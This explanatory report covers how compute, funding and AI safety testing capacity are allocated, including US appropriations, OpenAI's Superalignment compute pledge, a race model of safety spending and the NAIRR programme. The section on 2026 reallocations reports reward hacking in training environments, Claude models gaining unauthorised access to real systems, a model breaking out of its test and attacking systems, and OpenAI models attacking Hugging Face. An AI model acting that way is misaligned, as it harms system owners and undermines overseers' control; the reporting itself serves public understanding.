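# How compute, money and safety testing capacity are shared out among AI developers and government agencies

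## What is shared out, who decides, and by what rules

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on three scarce resources: computing power, money, and the capacity to test AI systems for danger. Companies, universities and government agencies compete for them. Company executives decide how many chips each team gets. Cloud providers rent computers to customers. Legislatures approve public funding, and officials choose who may use a public supercomputer. An *allocation* is a decision to give a user a stated amount of a scarce resource for a stated time or purpose.

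### Compute, money and evaluation capacity

*Compute* is computing power for training, running or testing AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a single large model may take thousands of them working together for months. People measure compute in processors, arithmetic operations or *processor-hours* (one AI chip used for one hour). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip made by Nvidia.

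AI developers get money from customers, investors and lenders. Public laboratories and agencies get theirs mainly from government budgets, which follow a slower schedule and set legal conditions on how the money may be spent.

*Evaluation capacity* is the staff, tests, compute, secure facilities and model access that an evaluator needs to test AI systems. The tests that matter most for safety are those of *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Many evaluators want to test these models before release (*pre-deployment evaluation*), but an outside evaluator can do so only if the developer gives it access, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

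Having one of these resources does not guarantee having another. Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, had trouble getting enough compute in 2026. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's quarterly capital spending of $45.2 billion fell short of analysts' predictions, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer.

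After chips are delivered, someone still has to install, power and connect them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

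A buyer who needs computing power quickly can rent existing machines, but that leaves less for others. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of its competitor xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 the price of a processor-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. At prices 30% higher, a university with a fixed grant can buy 23% fewer hours.

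Evaluators are even harder to get at short notice. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid or growing a pathogen, an evaluator needs to know that field as well as machine learning, and some tests also require a security clearance. Even an agency with a full staff and its own chips cannot test an unreleased model on a company's servers without access to it. But permission to test a model for two weeks is little use to a team with nobody free to do it.

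### Who holds the machines and the money

Governments and universities once owned most of the large computers suited to AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) adds up the performance of about 500 such systems by type of owner. Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines of mixed ownership make up the rest. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7.

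The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single large system can move the percentages. Pilz and colleagues nonetheless treat the shift towards private ownership as robust. The true private share is probably higher than the measured one, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. No newer split between public and private owners has appeared. Epoch AI later counted the chips that large buyers have acquired, which is a slightly different measure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That leaves at most 29% for all governments, universities and other companies combined.

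The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, image generators, and the recommendation systems behind advertising and social media feeds. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with the company's internal products. So a chip may be allocated two or three times, by its owner, by the company renting it and by that company's managers, before anyone uses it for research.

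Spending is even more lopsided than ownership. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally by an industry commentator, adds up what the four largest spenders told investors in October 2026 about their capital expenditure for the year. Chittum reports the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. On the public side, the European policy think tank interface describes the European Union's fund for "AI gigafactories", five planned sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The US figures come from *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analyses for members of Congress.

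| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | All capital spending in 2026 |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | About a third of the capital cost of each site, over several years |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | About $8.75 billion | All its work in fiscal year 2026 |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $1.85 billion | All its work in fiscal year 2026 |

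The four companies spend roughly $2 billion a day, which adds up to the NSF's annual budget in under five days. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Amazon's includes warehouses and the companies rent much of what they build to others, sometimes to public bodies. But the NSF's budget has to cover nearly every non-medical science, so if anything, the comparison makes the public side look better funded than it is.

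### One machine for one year

The arithmetic of sharing is easiest to see on an invented machine. Suppose a country owns a supercomputer with 5,000 AI processors, and that repairs and gaps between jobs leave them in use 90% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the machine supplies

5,000 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 39.4 million processor-hours.

For a typical research project on the machine, researchers request 50,000 processor-hours, about what 64 processors supply in a month. The machine has capacity for 788 such projects a year.

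Now one team asks to train a large model on 4,096 of the processors for six months, or 4,380 hours. It needs

4,096 × 4,380 ≈ 17.9 million processor-hours,

which is 45.5% of the year's supply. Only 429 of the smaller projects still fit, so the single run displaces 359 of them.

The loss is concentrated in the half-year of the training run, which the yearly figure does not show. The machine supplies about 19.7 million processor-hours in that time, and the run takes 91% of them, leaving room for about 35 small projects instead of the usual 394. A doctoral student whose funding ends in that half-year does not benefit from an empty queue afterwards.

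The calculation leaves out what each use would produce, so it can't determine whether the exchange is worthwhile. The run might produce an open model that thousands of researchers use, or it might fail in its third month. The 359 projects might include a safety test that nobody else would fund. The calculation does show that a machine of this size cannot serve both purposes well at once. xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, would supply the same 17.9 million processor-hours in about four days at the same rate of use. A company with a machine like that can run the large job and hundreds of small ones at the same time, so it may never have to choose between them.

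### The rules for choosing

The operator of the hypothetical machine needs a rule for choosing between the one team and the 359. Six such rules are in common use, and most real programmes mix them.

Under *peer review*, applicants write proposals, specialists score them, and the operator allocates computing hours from the top of the ranking until none remain. This favours researchers who have a track record, time to write, and questions their colleagues already recognise as good. It also takes months, which is too slow for a test that someone must finish in the two weeks before a company releases a model.

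*Fixed shares* divide the machine among national laboratories, universities and companies before anyone applies. Weak users gain most, because stronger users cannot outbid them or jump the queue. However, a share protects them only for work that fits within it. A user with 20% of the invented machine gets 7.9 million processor-hours a year, enough for 157 small projects, but would need more than two years to accumulate the hours for the training run. The rule must also specify which total the share is taken from. One fifth of the processors an organisation owns today and one fifth of what it will own in four years can differ by a factor of ten or more, and outsiders can verify neither unless the owner publishes its total.

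An operator can instead give *priority to a named user*, who goes to the head of the queue or may interrupt other people's jobs. This suits emergencies and anything with a deadline. Other users wait longer, and their delays are easy to miss because operators announce the project they favoured and rarely count the ones they put off.

Selling hours at a *price* favours users with revenue or investors, and the operator doesn't have to judge anyone's science. A *subsidy* lowers the price for chosen groups, such as students or start-ups. It changes who can afford time on the machine but adds no processors unless the money goes into building more. If the price is low enough, requests exceed supply again, and the operator needs another of these rules to ration the hours.

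*First come, first served* is easy to run and hard to corrupt. It works for small jobs and for people who hear about the machine early and have their code ready. The 4,096-processor run would wait in the queue until that many processors were free at once, which might never happen on a busy machine without a reservation.

The last method is *official discretion*, where a minister, an agency head or a company executive decides case by case. It is quick, and the official can use information that cannot be made public, such as intelligence about an attack. It favours people who can reach the official. It is also the hardest method to contest, because a rejected applicant has no published standard to measure the decision against.

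The same rules apply to more than processor-hours. A testing agency that has staff for three evaluations but receives eight requests must rank the requests, and a developer that gives a limited group access to a dangerous model chooses the members by price, named priority or discretion. Public money has its own procedure, at least in the United States, where the Constitution forbids withdrawing money from the Treasury unless a law appropriates it.

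### How Congress decides what an agency may spend

US agencies need two kinds of law, which news reports often confuse. An *authorization* creates an agency or programme, sets out its duties, and may name a sum that Congress could later provide. An *appropriation* supplies the money. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that Congress may fund an authorized programme below the named sum or not at all, even if the authorization sets that sum at "not less than" a certain amount.

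An agency can have a legal duty but lack the money to carry it out. The duty still applies, a principle that Saturno traces to an 1886 court decision, but the agency generally may not pay for the work with funds that Congress gave for something else. A law ordering a government office to test every frontier model would not by itself provide the money to hire testers. A lack of authorization is less of an obstacle. If Congress appropriates money for a programme that no law has authorized, members can object under the rules of their chamber, but once the bill becomes law the agency may spend the money.

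The yearly appropriations process starts when the president sends Congress a budget request, which is due by the first Monday in February. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the steps that follow. Each agency submits a detailed justification. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees. Each subcommittee questions officials at hearings and drafts one of 12 annual bills, which goes to the full committee and then to the floor. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it. The law sets the amount, purpose and period of the funding, and the executive generally may not spend more or less than it provides.

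Committees also write reports to go with the bills. These reports tell agencies in more detail how to use their money. They are usually not legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committee will write next year's bill.

Each subcommittee has a spending ceiling, so the agencies in its bill compete for money. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST and the NSF, both important to public AI research, along with NASA, the FBI and federal prisons. It also funds CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

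The budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, shows how far apart a request and an appropriation can lie. The Congressional Research Service sets the administration's request beside what Congress enacted for the year before:

| | Enacted, 2026 | Requested, 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Commerce, Justice, Science bill | $82.6 billion | $75.2 billion | −9% |
| Department of Justice | $37.1 billion | $41.9 billion | +13% |
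| Department of Commerce | $11.1 billion | $9.7 billion | −12% |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | −54% |
| NSF | About $8.75 billion | About $3.96 billion | −55% |

Congress had not adopted these proposed cuts by 30 November. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that the House had passed three bills by then, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law. Such delays are normal, as Saturno and Lynch count only four years since the 1970s in which Congress finished all its regular bills on time, most recently for fiscal year 1997.

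When spending bills are late, Congress passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies funded at last year's rate. An agency without funds must stop most of its work. The resolution President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 ran to 11 December, and Trapnell (2026) pointed out in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that agencies would face a third funding lapse that year if nothing replaced it.

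A stopgap, or continuing resolution, generally funds existing programmes at last year's rate. At that rate NIST can draw on roughly $364 million for the 72 days to 11 December, compared with about $168 million under the administration's request. But most continuing resolutions forbid agencies to start anything new, so a testing programme that Congress approved in principle over the summer has to wait. Congress can make exceptions through "anomalies", clauses that give a particular programme more money or an exemption. If nobody secures one for an office, its funding stays at the previous year's level. The White House asked for several anomalies in the next stopgap, including money for its Golden Dome missile defence and NASA's Artemis space programme, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

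### Civilian governance and the means of challenge

*Civilian governance* means that legislatures and civilian agencies, rather than military or intelligence bodies, make the decisions, with public budgets and opportunities for challenge. The distinction is not completely sharp, because Congress also funds the Pentagon, through the same committees. Civilian and military governance differ in who directs the work once it is funded and in how much of it outsiders can see. Visibility matters because secrecy weakens most of the tools people use to contest a decision.

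Hearings are the most regular of those tools. Every year the subcommittees can make officials explain in public how they used the last appropriation and why they want the next one. Letters are quicker, and a few legislators can write to an agency or a company and publish their questions. Letters are also weaker because the recipient can often ignore them, though a committee can follow up with a subpoena.

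Audits examine the accounts in more detail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has a legal mandate to investigate all matters related to "the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money". Saturno notes that neither the executive branch nor the courts consider the GAO's legal opinions binding. Court orders are binding, but a court can rule only after someone with a legal right at stake brings a case, and the processor-hours or the testing window may be gone by the time it rules.

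These tools work far better on public decisions than on private ones. A legislator can ask a company how it divides its chips between products and safety research, but has no appropriation to withhold and usually no public account to audit. The company's own promises, its contracts and its regulators have to constrain its decisions instead.

Elections are the slowest way to influence how resources are shared out, but they can change all the other ways because the winners choose the committee chairs. The US elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, describes the effect on bills that were already partly written. Senator Patty Murray, who was due to take over the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted a stopgap funding bill into January so that the incoming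 majority could settle the year's spending, including the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, whose Senate text had come out only on 12 November. She would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president.

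## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made an unusually specific promise to use a fifth of its compute for research on controlling future AI systems. Less than a year later it dissolved the main team doing that research, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received the promised compute.

### The wording of the pledge

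OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post announcing a new research team called Superalignment. *Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team aimed to solve it within four years for systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

OpenAI's plan needed a lot of computing power because it involved training or running large models, often many times. The company wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up. To check that system, it would use AI models to help evaluate other models, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

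OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to safety research. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI specified the percentage but little else. It did not say whether "secured" compute meant only chips already running or also capacity it had contracted for but not received. It also described the recipient inconsistently. The post's opening lines introduce the new team and then dedicate the 20% to "this effort". A later passage dedicates it to solving superintelligence alignment, work to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". Under the later wording, OpenAI could count other departments' work towards the 20%.

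The team did not know how to calculate its share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Whichever it was, the words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute that year and its total doubled annually. A fifth of 100 is 20 units, and it remains 20 units however much the company buys afterwards:

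| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Safety's share at 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Safety's share at 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Safety's share at 2, 2, 2 and then 14 units | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

If total compute starts at 100 units and grows by a factor of *g* each year, a promise of 20 units a year is 20% ÷ *g*ⁿ⁻¹ of the total in year *n*.

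OpenAI's compute spending has been more than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, and reports that it committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. A fifth of the 2024 sum would be 2.7% of the 2026 sum. The pledge dates from 2023, when OpenAI probably had less compute. Dollars are only a rough measure of compute because its price changes.

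### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI allocated the team far less than a fifth in its quarterly compute budgets. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra processors for new projects, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

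OpenAI announced a fixed share of its compute, but its executives allocated the chips at their discretion. Without an agreed formula, Leike's team could not show that any particular refusal broke the promise.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. One source told Kahn that a shortage of compute kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not describe them, so it is hard to judge what was lost.

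The sources disagreed about when the team's compute problems started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman, then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five sources said the problems got worse after that, and sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If that is right, the boardroom fight worsened an existing shortage.

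Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Silicon Republic reported that he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. On 17 May, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. About 25 people were still on the team. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, a former OpenAI safety researcher testified at a trial in May 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded. The reports from May 2024 are more likely to have the date right.

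Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the next day. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that it was hard to make a new technology safe for the first time. They thanked Leike and called for "rigorous testing" and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Altman and Brockman also accepted that meeting OpenAI's safety bar might delay releases, Business Insider reported.

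OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike's public complaint supports the sources' account of a shortage, but Kahn gives no figure for how much compute the team received.

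The pledge's wording also makes a breach difficult to prove. The four years ran to July 2027. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year, a team with 1% or 2% after ten months would have been on schedule. OpenAI dissolved the team, the most obvious recipient, before anyone could check whether the compute would arrive.

### Where a developer's compute goes

A frontier developer uses compute to serve customers, to train the models it will release, and to run experiments before a release. Running a finished model is called *inference*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference, about a quarter of its compute spending, and about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D). This is the most detailed published breakdown for OpenAI.

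Epoch AI started from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research spending at $2 billion. It combined research with training because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates the two. The figures include projections for the last quarter and probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

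Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute. It calculated the cost of each run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, or from the number of operations where it could not use the first method. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the group, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, compared with 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock market. The companies spent the rest on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

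This breakdown has no separate line for safety. Alignment experiments would fall under R&D, and the cost of automatically monitoring customers' conversations could fall under inference.

In 2024, 20% of OpenAI's R&D compute was worth an estimated total of about $1 billion, twice the cost of the final training runs for everything it released. To give safety research that much, OpenAI would have had to take most of it from other teams' experiments or from the compute used to serve customers, because trimming the final runs would not have freed enough.

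### Safety spending in a race

Competition is one reason executives might refuse such requests. Chips used for safety experiments cannot be used at the same time to improve the next product, and a competitor may release its own first. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this trade-off mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023).

In the model, several developers race for a single prize. Each buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Performance *p* and safety *s* depend on the amounts as follows:

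*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. When the exponent θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A high θ means a large *safety tax*, the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

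A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's combined performance. Its odds of avoiding causing a disaster are *s* to one, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, while in another only the winner can. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer *i* suffers a loss *dᵢ*. Every developer pays for its compute either way. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

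They found that when the developers are identical, dearer compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ).

If α = β = ½, quadrupling compute doubles performance. In that case, when θ is 2, doubling everything multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71, which lowers a 90% chance to 86%. When θ is ½, it multiplies the odds by 1.19, which raises a 90% chance to 91%. More expensive compute has the opposite effect because developers buy less of it. It therefore lowers the risk of disaster when extra performance creates danger faster than extra safety work removes it, and otherwise raises the risk.

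A small compute subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, because the recipient uses the cheaper compute to compete harder. A very large subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because competitors can no longer keep up and the recipient can afford to spend on safety. That result assumes that developers lose something in a disaster and that the prize is fixed. It no longer strictly holds if developers also value having a more powerful system sooner.

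The best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on the safety tax. When the tax is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is better than helping its weaker competitor, because a comfortable lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. When the tax is very high, giving no subsidy can be best. When the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the leader backfires because the weaker developer skimps on safety to catch up.

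Jensen and colleagues found that government help for the more cautious developer reliably reduces the risk of a disaster only when its competitor thinks safety is almost trivially easy and when only the winner can cause one. If the two developers' views of how easy safety is differ less, a subsidy for the cautious one can push its competitor to take more risks than the cautious one can offset. This matters to governments that subsidise compute for AI companies, as India and the European Union do.

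The model has serious limits. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them, and they call the results "robust observations" rather than strict mathematics. Compute is the only input, so the model leaves out hiring researchers. Developers all make a single choice at the same time, know one another's circumstances, and cannot enter or leave the race. They value safety only because a disaster would lose them money or the prize. The least certain assumption is that safety improves smoothly with compute, which rests on a few benchmarks. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to make chips more or less expensive.

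OpenAI's refusals are consistent with the model, in which developers hold back on safety when competition is intense. They are equally consistent with managers having thought the team's projects were weak, or with the aftermath of the boardroom fight.

### Would a fixed share work?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers have asked for about a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A share of the current budget grows with the company, so it does not shrink as OpenAI's pledge did. A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute alone would have been about $1.7 billion.

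Jensen and colleagues did not study fixed shares, but their equations allow a rough calculation. In the high-tax case (α = β = ½ and θ = 2), a developer that raises its safety share from a fifth to a third without changing its total compute improves its odds of avoiding disaster by a factor of about 1.55. A later 2.4-fold increase in total compute cancels that gain. OpenAI's planned spending roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. When the safety tax is that high, even a constant third cannot keep up with growth, so the share would have to rise.

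Under the same assumptions, if two identical companies each spend a fifth on safety and one of them raises its share to a third, its chance of winning the race falls only from 50% to about 48%. If both raise their share, neither falls behind the other. Real executives may expect a much larger disadvantage, particularly if being a few months late would lose them customers or investors.

A more practical objection is that safety and capability work are often the same work. Leike's earlier alignment team at OpenAI studied how to train AI systems using human feedback. Such training makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers and more useful to paying customers. Jensen and colleagues allow for such cases with a θ of zero or less, citing self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. A company with a one-third target could meet it by relabeling a good deal of ordinary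 product work as safety work, without changing what it does.

The overlap also raises the question of where to put safety researchers. OpenAI moved the Superalignment staff into its wider research arm. Holmes considers the case for this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but notes that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it earlier, but their compute can then no longer be distinguished from the rest of the research budget. OpenAI later disbanded its mission alignment team too and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

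Some safety work is still easy to identify. Nobody trains a deliberately misaligned model to sell it, and many tests of whether a monitor catches sabotage have no commercial purpose either. A rule that counted only this kind of work would be harder to cheat, but it would miss safety work that also improves the product, and one-third would be far too high a share for such a narrow category.

### Reallocations after the incidents of 2026

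In 2026 Anthropic moved people and machines to safety work without announcing a percentage. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mainly responds to incidents the company disclosed that July, but the largest move it describes came earlier. In early April the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using large numbers of autonomous AI agents.

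Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. It also paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its *reinforcement learning* environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. It had been producing new environments faster than its staff could check them, and some allowed *reward hacking*, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. During the roughly month-long freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

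These efforts left a gap in the oversight of tests, especially those run by outside companies. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a contractor's misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The 150 engineers had been working on other parts of the company's defences, and Anthropic admits that it did not monitor evaluations closely enough.

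After the July disclosure, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person, and it extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. By 31 August, most of the paused training had resumed.

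Anthropic believes that its spring work prevented worse behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments it knew were flawed. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while several publicly available Claude models behaved much better. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence for the value of the April freeze, because nobody trained a model on the ordinary mix of environments from before the repairs.

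OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman said OpenAI was "looking into every single piece of our pipeline". Fortune found no evidence for some observers' suspicion that OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models' hacking skills, and reported that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed.

Pauses and transfers are easier to confirm than a percentage of compute, because employees and customers notice when a feature or training run stops. They are also temporary. Anthropic did not say what share of its staff the 150 engineers were or how much compute the freeze left idle.

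No developer appears to publish a figure that an outsider could audit for the share of its compute that goes to safety. Denain and Wu note that AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. For Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI has separated R&D compute from other compute and, where it could, from staff costs, but it has no separate category for safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders may be able to check whether the company meets these goals, but not what share of its resources it used to do so. Both OpenAI and Anthropic may have to reveal more if they go public, as MiniMax and Z.ai did. A prospectus could supply the total needed to calculate safety's share, but to check that share, an auditor would also need a definition of safety work and access to records of which teams used the chips.

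## The National AI Research Resource in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of compute, data and AI models. The NSF leads it, together with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profit groups. NAIRR mainly reviews applications and sends successful applicants to supercomputers and cloud services that other organisations own.

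### From a task force to an operations centre

In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the NSF and the White House science office to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible. The resulting task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, and met in public 11 times, according to the NSF. In its final report, the task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion, the American Institute of Physics reported.

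The NSF started a pilot without that money. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order giving the agency 90 days to launch it (NSF, 2024), and it opened in January 2024. An NSF official told a hearing that agencies were paying for the pilot out of their existing budgets and that companies were contributing goods and services.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. It continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an operations centre. In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run one.

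On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the centre jointly with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*. The two institutions will build one website for all applicants, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. Bruch reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects, which may leave out some of the educators.

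The San Diego team has a year to replace the pilot's website and propose how it will handle applications. Until it takes over, the pilot's separately funded teams continue to do that work. The NSF will review the centre after two years and may renew the award for another five, depending on the centre's performance, the agency's priorities and the money available.

### Who pays for the machines

The award is $7 million a year. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from using the money to acquire or operate research computers. The centre also gets no money for its own research projects or for competitions to choose which machines join NAIRR.

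The NSF pays for many of the machines through separate awards to university computing centres. Johnson's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes a $5.3 million award to San Diego for 34 servers with four H100s each, plus storage and two years of support. That is about $39,000 per chip with everything included. The NSF also paid for new chips at Purdue University and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

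The NSF office responsible for this work spent $249 million in fiscal year 2025, but that sum also covered networks, software and training (NSF, 2026). A separate construction account pays for a much larger facility in Texas. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists a total cost of about $457 million for the facility and an expected opening in fiscal year 2027. The Energy Department also provides computing time on some of its own systems.

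In August 2026 the NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs. Each hub will receive $4–12 million over five years, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). The money is for coordination, training and courses, and hub members must secure the computing themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in NSF's announcement that regional partners could pool more compute than any federal programme could supply alone. That may be true in states with wealthy universities, donors or a willing legislature. Elsewhere, a consortium could win money for staff and still struggle to secure computing.

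### One application from start to finish

Applicants must work in the United States, at a university, non-profit organisation or government agency, or at a start-up or small business with a federal grant. Most resources are open to non-citizens. The project must involve AI, and the team must share its results openly.

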